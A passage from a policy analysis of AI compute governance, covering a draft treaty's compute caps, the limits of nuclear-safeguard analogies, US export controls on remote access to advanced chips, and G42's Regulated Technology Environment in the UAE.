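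Under the limit suggested in the MIRI agreement, controls would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because the limit is based on computing power rather than the number of chips, a cluster of newer, faster chips would reach it with fewer than 16. The agreement would also cap the computation used to train a model at 10^24 operations.

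The two limits are consistent with each other. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations. They would need almost 2,000 years for 5 × 10^26, roughly the size of the largest training runs when the agreement came out. Critics could therefore object that the limit is far too strict, since a university laboratory could exceed it and still be far from the frontier.

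But the calculation assumes that each cluster works alone. Sixteen clusters of exactly 16 chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, could reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days, using chips worth some $8 million in total. To match the largest runs in the same time, a cheater would need about 8,000 such clusters. A limit this low gives a wide margin against a secret frontier-scale run, but a much thinner one against runs just above the cap. The definition of a cluster is also crucial, because if only chips in the same room count as one cluster, an owner can stay within the limit by spreading chips across more rooms.

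### Where chips differ from plutonium

Ansari finds parallels between chips and nuclear material, including their civilian and military uses and their concentrated supply chains. But unlike plutonium, chips don't emit radiation that detectors can pick up at a border. Smuggled chips also leave no particles on the walls, so an inspector who arrives after a secret cluster has been moved has little to sample.

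A more basic difference is that plutonium accounting tracks the dangerous material itself, while chip accounting tracks the equipment used to make dangerous models. A reactor is a closer comparison, and the IAEA monitors how reactors are used as well as stocks of material. Operators record how much heat a reactor has produced, and inspectors can use this to estimate how much plutonium it has made. This works because heat and plutonium production have a fixed physical relationship. A data center's electricity use has no such relationship to the abilities of the models trained there. The same amount of electricity can serve chatbot users or train a forbidden model, and the chips look identical afterward.

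The significant quantity also doesn't translate well to AI. The 8 kg figure for plutonium depends on what it takes to build a bomb, which changes little over time, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or improve an existing model with typically less than 1% of the computing used in its original training. A cap that is safe this year may be too high in three years, so a treaty would need a procedure for lowering it, and its members would have to agree to each reduction.

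The material balance equation fails for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the account still balances to zero after a theft. Scher and Thiergart accept this and propose combining strong security to keep the weights inside a data center with close monitoring of what the model does there. An inspector would then check the practices that the operator applies at the site boundary.

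Baker nevertheless argued in earlier work, quoted by Ansari, that with certain preparations the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. This is plausible for counting chips, which is simpler than weighing plutonium powder. It is less plausible for monitoring how chips are used, because the instruments for that do not yet exist. The nuclear regime also took decades to build, and inspectors enter a country only with its consent.

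### Training across distant sites

Most of these schemes assume that large training runs take place in large data centers, because conventional training requires very fast connections between chips. Thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange their results after every small step. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a long stretch, and the sites then combine their changes and continue.

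According to research that Ansari cites, startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. The sites in one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Ansari also cites a finding that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. This research doesn't settle whether these methods can keep up with the most capable models, and 10 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. The evidence shows that distant sites can train a useful model together, but it doesn't yet show that they could secretly train one of the best.

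Even this is enough to get around a limit applied to each site separately. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

Scher and Thiergart reply with three proposals. The first is to track chips as well as data centers, starting at the factory, so that each chip stays accounted for wherever it goes. The second is to monitor even fairly small sites, since several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. The third is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside, which is enough to send users the text a model produces but not to exchange training updates with other sites.

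Whether such a limit would work depends on how tight it is. A model of 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it once every 38 minutes requires about 70 megabits per second, which a home fiber connection can provide. One proposal that Ansari describes would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte per second, more than 100 times that rate. A much tighter cap could still allow ordinary service. If the 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at four bytes each, sending the output would require only about 3 megabits per second.

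A cap between 3 and 70 megabits could therefore work, at least for this model. Training larger models would be easier to block because their updates are bigger. But developers can compress the updates or synchronize less often, and a customer who wants video instead of text needs far more bandwidth. Ansari rates limits imposed by external equipment as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative, and notes that nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate work.

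Mueller takes the most skeptical position in this debate. In Ansari's summary, Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take total control of the world's computers, which is unrealistic at best. This objection is strong against a treaty meant to stop every dangerous model, especially as small models improve, but weaker against one aimed at the largest training runs. Those runs still take on the order of 100,000 specialized chips, and a registry that recorded each chip at the factory would still list them if they were spread over thousands of rooms.

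If a zone is defined by tracking individual chips, a chip stays in the zone wherever it goes, and sites that work together count together. US export rules now raise the same problem of when to count sites together for *linked data centers*, which are separate sites networked to work as one pooled resource. The IAEA's rules already allow it to merge areas at distinct sites into a single account. It can do this for plutonium whenever the merger suits its verification needs, because a shipment between two plants requires a truck and leaves a record at both ends. But two data centers can become one cluster through a change in network settings, and inspectors who visit once a year would have to rely on someone else to tell them about it.

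## US export controls: from approved places to controlled uses

The United States controls who gets advanced AI chips mainly through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license to send certain goods abroad. The regulations also cover reexports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. When BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022, whether a license was needed depended on the destination country. Since November 19, 2026, it also depends on who uses the chips over a network, even if the chips never move.

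### Countries and headquarters

The first rules, from October 2022, required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in China. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a second package effective November 17, 2023, kept that requirement and closed loopholes. One loophole involved foreign subsidiaries, since under a rule based only on destination, a Chinese company could buy chips through an office in Singapore and run them there.

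BIS therefore added a headquarters test. Exporters need a license if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is. That group consists of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Companies that meet this test are called "covered companies" below. The test applies wherever the company's office is, and BIS repeated this in guidance dated May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

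Neither test clearly applied to renting. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A covered company could apparently rent chips it was not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips, as data centers there began selling computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China, but Chinese customers could get much the same computing power by renting.

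### Approved data centers

In September 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program, which approved named sites. It extended an older program in which BIS vets a foreign company once, and US exporters can then ship to that company without applying for a license each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS wanted to make exports to data centers "quick and reliable".

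BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required applicants to describe the site's physical security and its logical security (the controls on accounts, software and network connections). Applicants also had to explain which staff had access, list their customers and accept on-site reviews. The host country's government had to assure the US that the technology would be safe and secure.

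Officials could check the fences and locks on a visit, but the customer list was much harder to verify because a customer might be buying for someone else.

The evidence also had to stay accurate. With individual licenses, BIS could reassess an operator whenever an exporter applied. Under the program, shipments could continue under the original approval, so a site that relaxed its customer checks might keep receiving chips until a review found the problem. Like a poultry compartment, an approved data center had a fixed address on a government list, and its status depended on the operator's conduct.

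### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was much more ambitious. Published on January 15, in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country. BIS sorted countries into tiers, with easier terms for close allies. For other countries, the terms depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted and what security it agreed to.

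The rule kept the approval of data center operators but split it into two types. A universal approval would let an operator build in many countries, while a national approval would cover one country at a time. Small buyers could also receive up to 26.9 million units of computing power per year, or about 1,700 advanced chips, without a license.

For the first time, BIS also put model weights on the list of controlled items. The control applied to certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

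Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). That month, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it. The replacement took a year and a half, and meanwhile companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

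### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. The rule refers to "SI" chips and models because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

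Its central provision is an end-use control, which depends on what an item is used for and for whom, not only on where it is sent. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data center, in any foreign country, that provides or will provide covered companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". BIS reviews applications case by case.

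The control also applies to US-origin chips built into foreign-made servers. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, foreign data centers run by American companies are not exempt. Such a company could own the building and the chips, employ all the staff and still need a license because of one customer.

### How many chips reach the threshold

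Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, it performs half as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips.

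At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s stay just under 12,000,000 and 758 exceed it. National Law Review gives the equivalent for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

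The threshold is low by the industry's standards. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and about 42 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. They would use about 1 megawatt, assuming roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, it will take fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster.

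The old allowance for small buyers was more than twice as high, but it limited how much an exporter could ship to a customer in a year. The new threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, regardless of when the chips were shipped. A data center with 10,000 H100s is under the threshold if it rents 400 of them to Chinese companies, which amounts to 6.3 million TPP, while a data center with only 800 H100s is over it if it rents them all to Chinese companies.

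### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. To prevent this, BIS adds up covered companies' access across linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, even if the operator has not laid its own cable.

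Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two sites in different cities. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the sites are separate. If the operator links them, they provide 15.8 million TPP together and the operator needs a license, even though it has added no chips or customers.

Large operators increasingly want such links. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that many sites cannot get enough power, cooling or space for the biggest clusters, so companies are developing networks that join buildings, campuses and regions. Google's Virgo network, introduced in 2026, is meant to make a campus work as a single system. Cisco and Marvell are working on equipment for longer distances.

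It is safest for an operator of this kind to assume that its sites count together. Morrison Foerster suggests considering whether to separate the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. Separation would bring back a boundary, this time inside the operator's own network, and an auditor would have to check that engineers had not routed work across it.

The definition works less well if the customer creates the link. Suppose ten unrelated operators each rent 700 H100s (11.1 million TPP per site) to the same Chinese company. The company could train one model on all 7,000 chips, using methods that need little communication between sites. BIS could argue that the sites are digitally linked, but the operators could reply that they have pooled nothing and did not know of each other. Even if BIS is right about the definition, it would have difficulty showing that any of the operators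 or their suppliers knew the sites were linked.

### When a change of use counts as a transfer

Most export controls take effect when goods are shipped, but a data center can keep taking on new customers for years afterward. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires its own license.

For example, a data center in Poland might buy 1,000 H100s to serve European hospitals. Two years later it loses the hospitals as customers and rents all the chips to a Chinese company. The chips are in the same racks and have the same owner, but this legally counts as a transfer. The Polish operator is responsible for getting the license, even if another company imported the chips.

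An operator can come to need a license without taking on a new customer. If a Chinese group buys one of the European customers, that customer's ultimate parent changes and the chips it rents start to count toward the threshold. An operator who checked the customer only at the start would miss this.

Anyone who ships covered items without a license must tell the recipient in advance that switching to the restricted use later requires BIS's authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The recipient must also follow BIS's guidance on know-your-customer checks. The notice prevents the recipient from claiming ignorance, but it doesn't let the exporter see what happens in the data center afterward.

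### What an exporter has to know

The control depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS has made it risky for an exporter to avoid knowledge by asking its customers few questions. To show that it lacked knowledge, an exporter must get information from the data center about the checks it makes on its own customers, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control those customers, and must be able to give that information to BIS.

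If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This shifts the burden of missing records from the regulator to the exporter. The presumption could also affect innocent data centers, since local privacy law or a confidentiality clause may prevent an operator from naming its customers.

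The checks also have to cover more than the data center's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says the control extends to a data center whose permitted customer trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. A chip seller may have to learn about the data center, the data center's customer and the customer's client. Each of them knows its own business partners best but has a commercial reason not to look closely for problems.

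This evidence is weaker than what the site approval program required. US officials could visit an approved site, whereas an exporter's file consists largely of the data center's own account of its checks. BIS can still impose conditions when it grants a license, but a data center that reports less than 12,000,000 TPP of covered use doesn't need one. Operators with the most to hide may therefore receive less scrutiny from BIS than others.

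BIS gave itself a way to act on better information without changing the rule. It can notify a company by letter that the company needs a license to send specified items to a particular person or destination. Intelligence about one suspicious data center could lead to such a letter.

### Shopping recommendations and existing customers

Computing for a *commercial recommender system* can be exempt from the license requirement. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as online retailers and social media companies do for their users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the system is designed and used exclusively for this purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

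The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow as written but hard to verify. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so an auditor would need accurate records of every job.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips. Exporters with shipments already on the way had 30 days to complete them under the old rules.

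### Five countries with a license requirement of their own

BIS still uses lists of countries. The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. A separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS can add other countries. It also threatens consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

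Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers report every month. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, these reports would give BIS something like the opening inventory of a material balance area for new chips sent to these buyers, but wouldn't identify who used the chips.

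The two requirements apply independently. An American cloud company can send H100s to its own data center in Malaysia without a country license, but would need a license under the end-use control if it rented 758 of them to a Chinese company.

The destination requirement makes up for some weaknesses of the end-use control. A customs officer or exporter can see that a shipment is going to Malaysia, but not what the buyer will do with it in two years. However, the requirement also makes BIS review sales to many ordinary businesses, and a diverter can avoid it by moving to a country that isn't on the list.

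### What BIS removed

The November rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, and ended the Data Center Validated End User program. The general program for validated end users remains, but data centers no longer have a dedicated approval with its own list of security evidence.

This leaves a gap in the new control. A data center with excellent customer records but poor physical security may satisfy the customer test even if someone steals its chips. The site program examined both customers and security. BIS may still examine security when a license is needed, but the end-use control itself concerns who gets the computing power.

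BIS also removed the special entry that controlled model weights, so the export rules now restrict the chips used to make a model but have no such entry for the weights themselves. If a covered company lawfully trains a model on 700 rented H100s in Poland, the new end-use control does not stop it from downloading the weights and running them in China.

### What the definition leaves unclear

WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access", although the term is in its title. The rule also doesn't specifically define how much computing power is "significant" enough to put an existing data center under the 90-day deadline, though BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind. It is also unclear which legal prohibition the license for such a data center would lift, since the operator may have imported its chips lawfully.

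Another problem is that TPP measures speed, so a limit on TPP doesn't by itself limit the total amount of computing. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it with 19,200. A limit on chip-hours would be closer to what matters for training, but someone would have to keep a running total for every covered customer.

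A customer's chip use is also hard to measure on a shared service. If a Chinese company rents 100 whole servers, the operator can add up the chips in them. If the company instead sends questions to a chat model that serves a million users on 5,000 chips, its share changes from second to second. Counting all 5,000 chips as the company's access would cover almost any large service, while counting only the chips processing its questions at a given moment would cover very few.

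The rule's text doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip in an American building hasn't been exported, so a control on exports and foreign transfers doesn't apply. A provider might therefore need a license for 800 H100s used by a Chinese company in Singapore, but not for the same number in Virginia. American authorities can investigate a site in Virginia more easily, which is some reason for the difference, but the computing power is equally useful to the customer in both places.

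### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but WilmerHale questions whether the act supports every part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It had also called on Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation to regulate such access.

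The best defense of the rule is that it regulates chips, not cloud services. Export law has long restricted goods according to how buyers will use them, and a chip is still a good when its user is remote. This argument seems strong for chips that an American exporter has not yet sold, because BIS could refuse to allow their export. It is weaker for a foreign operator that has owned its chips for years and only takes on a new customer, because BIS then has to persuade a court that a chip can be "transferred" while staying in the same place under the same owner.

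BIS now says that its 2023 headquarters test already covered some remote use. The test applies to exports "for an entity" that is a covered company, and BIS reads this to include cases where a covered company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of the data center's total computing power. BIS says companies that violated the requirement should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

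This older test can apply where the new one does not. If a data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, it provides that company with 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. But 60% of its capacity goes to a covered company, so on BIS's reading the exporter may have needed a license since 2023. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, 800 chips rented to the same company would exceed the new threshold but make up only 8% of the total. Operators therefore have to track both how much TPP they rent to covered companies and what share of their capacity it represents.

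Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had been there all along. BIS does have a textual argument, since buying chips for one customer's use is arguably buying them "for" that customer. The 2009 advice concerned the service of providing computing power, not the reason someone exported the chips. But companies had little warning that BIS would draw this distinction. In May 2026, BIS told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Penalizing deals made before November 2026 would be harder to justify than enforcing the prohibition from now on.

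### The reasons BIS gives

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. It argues that if a Chinese company may not buy a chip, it should not get the same computing power by renting the chip in another country. BIS fears that such companies could train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. In a press release, BIS (2026) said it also wants to promote American technology for legitimate commercial use worldwide.

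The comparison with buying is sound for computing power, though BIS has become more willing to allow sales. In January 2026, BIS began to consider individual licenses for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200, if the exports meet certain conditions. The buyer's customer checks must prevent unauthorized remote access. Buying and renting are therefore both possible with a license, and the November rule mainly ensures that BIS also reviews large rentals.

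Renting also lets the controlling government have access withdrawn later, which selling does not. An operator can close the account of a customer it finds working for a foreign military, but a chip sold to a buyer in Shenzhen cannot be taken back. One could argue on these grounds that the US should prefer rentals to sales. The argument only works if the operator knows what its customers are doing and is willing to lose their business.

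BIS's press release states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The rule's future may depend partly on which agency prevails, since BIS has to process the licenses and can revise the text after the comment period.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about BIS's authority by letting it directly control remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026. In mid-November, WilmerHale reported that it had some bipartisan support but had not become law. If it became law, BIS would still have to define how to count shared services or sites that a customer has linked.

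The AI Overwatch Act concerns chip sales more than rentals. It would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and would give Congress time to block them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, but it still needed votes in both chambers. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, covers chip location checks. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

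## The Regulated Technology Environment in the United Arab Emirates

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that the UAE government effectively controls, has a zone for advanced US chips that it calls its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. It defines the RTE mainly by practices such as screening staff, logging activity and keeping regulated chips separate from its other systems. The US government has allowed large chip shipments to G42, but most of what is publicly known about the RTE comes from G42.

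### From Huawei to Microsoft

G42 once had ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, which worried US officials. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) explains that the deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies, negotiated with input from both governments. It commits the companies to follow US export law and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and the agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. The text of the agreement has not been released.

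Microsoft has said the agreement requires G42 to use know-your-customer checks that exclude Chinese entities. Beyond what the agreement required, G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies and agreed to screen business partners against a US government list of restricted parties.

In September 2024, the US approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's data center infrastructure. Chavez finds that the assurance agreement and this approval appear to cover only systems that Microsoft runs. G42's other AI projects therefore needed a separate arrangement.

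In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the export of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, their total processing performance (TPP) is about 1.9 billion, more than 150 times the amount that now triggers a license requirement when a data center rents computing power to Chinese companies. G42 (2025) announced that the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) would govern how it deployed the chips. It described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines, but did not name the guidelines.

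The two governments had discussed much larger numbers. Chavez cites reports of a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies building in the UAE. The November approval was for about a third of what G42 might receive in one year.

US and UAE officials met in a working group on March 26, 2026. Afterward, the State Department promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also called the RTE "already operational". This is the clearest public confirmation from the US side that the RTE exists, though it does not show how well the controls work.

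### The controls G42 describes

In an undated announcement, G42 lists physical and logical access controls, personnel screening, strict authorization, continuous monitoring and logging, and segregation. It has not published the procedures, but such controls usually work together. For example, the company would screen an engineer before she starts work, then authorize her for particular tasks, such as running a job on the regulated chips. Physical controls would determine whether she can enter the server hall, and logical controls would determine whether her account can reach the machines. Logs would record what she does. Segregation is meant to stop her from moving the job or its data to a system with weaker rules.

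The list does not mention checks on customers, though "authorization" may include them. G42 accepted such checks in its agreement with Microsoft. Without them, the other controls would do little to stop a Chinese company from using the chips through a respectable-looking customer.

G42 says the controls are in line with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An auditor learns little from this, because organizations choose controls from the catalog and adapt them to their own systems. If a control requires that administrators lose their access on the day they leave, for example, an auditor can test it by comparing personnel records with account records. To test the RTE's controls this way, the auditor would need to know which ones G42 chose, how it adapted them and which systems they cover.

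### A common operating picture

G42 also plans a "common operating picture", which would give continuous, verifiable information about where its US chips are, who controls them and what they are authorized to do. It would add location checks and cryptographic tracking of how much the chips are used. If it worked, officials could follow the chips between inspections instead of relying on periodic reports.

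G42's statements leave some doubt about how far work on the common operating picture has progressed. In November 2025, G42 wrote that the chip approval "builds on a common operating picture" developed by the two countries, suggesting that it already existed, though G42 may have meant only a shared understanding. In the later announcement, G42 described an "intent to develop and implement" the framework that would provide the picture. The State Department said after the March meeting that G42 and its US partners were still exploring the idea.

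| Element | Status | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls, staff screening, authorization, logging, segregation | Apparently operating | G42's description; the State Department's statement that the RTE is operational |
| Common operating picture, including location checks | Planned | G42's announcement; the State Department's remark that it was being explored |
| Cryptographic tracking of chip use | Planned | G42's announcement |
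| Use of the same model in other countries | An ambition | G42's announcement |

The tracking is the least clear part, because G42 promises "token-level tracking" of AI workloads without defining a token. If tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, the system could measure how much work each model did. If they are digital credentials, the system could record which jobs had permission to run. Neither kind of tracking would reveal whether a customer was acting for someone else.

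Who would run the system also matters. G42 mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live data feed to a quarterly meeting. If G42 collects the data and decides what to pass on, officials will get more frequent reports but will still be relying on the company's own account of its conduct.

### Several companies on one campus

The RTE may be hard to define at Stargate UAE, a campus G42 is building. The first phase of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Chavez expects G42 to own and operate the facilities while American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle run the models and cloud services. G42 says the November approval supports the project and that the RTE will govern the chips.

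If G42 controls entry to the building and OpenAI controls the user accounts, neither company can maintain the whole set of practices alone. An audit of G42 could confirm that only authorized technicians enter and still miss a barred customer with an OpenAI account. The audit would have to cover both companies and the points where one relies on the other.

Segregation also becomes harder as G42 grows. By late 2025, it had computing sites in Abu Dhabi, France and four US states. If it pooled a regulated cluster in Abu Dhabi with machines elsewhere, or let the same administrators manage both, the RTE would depend partly on the security of those other sites. An auditor would need a current map of the connections between sites as well as a list of chips.

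### A license requirement with named exceptions

Exporters need a US license to send advanced chips to the UAE unless everyone who receives or uses them is on a list of approved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created this list in July 2026 in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule also moved the UAE into a group that includes the closest US export control partners, which made it easier to send military and other sensitive goods to approved buyers there, but BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips.

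The substance of the UAE license requirement predates November 2026, although Holland & Knight describes it as new that month. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, which BIS was still enforcing in the UAE in July. The November rule abolished that requirement, so BIS probably needed a separate one to keep the UAE's position the same. The list of approved entities also dates from July.

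The July list covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud division, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Others can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Secretary considers US national security and foreign policy, as well as the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined", so a smaller company cannot easily tell what security it would need.

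Being on the list does not exempt G42 from controls on how it uses the chips. It would still need a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

The arrangement suggests that Washington trusts particular organizations more than the UAE as a whole. Even American companies face stricter rules there than in Malaysia. They need a license in the UAE unless they are on the list, whereas in Malaysia monthly supplier reports exempt them from the country requirement.

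The exception also applies to G42 by name, whether or not it maintains the RTE. The July rule never mentions the RTE and does not require G42 to keep its chips there. It doesn't name approved sites either, since the address column is marked "reserved" for both G42 and Core42. If G42 stopped keeping proper logs, it would remain on the list until BIS acted or its approval expired. Earlier licenses or unpublished agreements may contain security terms, but BIS has no regular occasion to add new ones when shipments don't need a license.

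### Must G42 become American?

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay approved.

Export control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. It is unclear whether incorporating in a US state would be enough, or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake to an American company or put its most sensitive operations under a separate US-controlled board. G42 replied that it already had substantial ties to the US and would comply with all applicable requirements. The Commerce Department's export control division did not respond.

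EnterpriseAM offers three explanations. Washington may want a chance to withdraw the approval if problems arise, leverage in its wider economic relationship with the UAE, or a stake in G42. The first would make most sense as a security measure, because an expiry date gives BIS a reason to demand fresh evidence. American ownership would improve security less. The owners might be easier for US courts and regulators to reach, but the same staff could keep running the same data centers with the same weaknesses.

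American ownership could also hurt G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and critical industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising them as much legal and political control as they would have if they owned all the technology. US law enforcement can use a warrant to get data from American companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

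The common operating picture could create a milder version of this conflict. The more US officials can see of how customers use the chips, the harder it is for G42 to promise those customers independence. G42 could limit the problem by reporting how many chips each customer used, without revealing the contents of their work. But a foreign ministry might consider even that information sensitive.

### What an outsider can check

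Anyone can confirm that G42 is on the BIS list, but no audit criteria, independent auditor or inspection findings for the RTE appear to be public. G42 calls the RTE a "gold standard" and says its safeguards provide "auditability", but auditability doesn't show that the RTE has passed an audit.

Inspection rights are also uncertain. In October 2025, before the chip approval, Chavez reported that US licenses were expected to require logging and auditability, and to give the US inspection rights. The July 2026 rule contains no inspection right specific to G42's data centers. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. This work may include visits to G42, but neither government appears to have published an account of one.

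The public evidence is therefore mostly the company's own statements. US officials may have seen much more. There are good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, since a detailed security plan could help an intruder. But G42 could name its auditor and publish the audit's scope, the period it covered and the number of failed controls without revealing much. Even a government that relies on another country's controls can disclose something about how it checked them, as Defra did when it published a report on its audit of American poultry compartments.

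### The back-door objection

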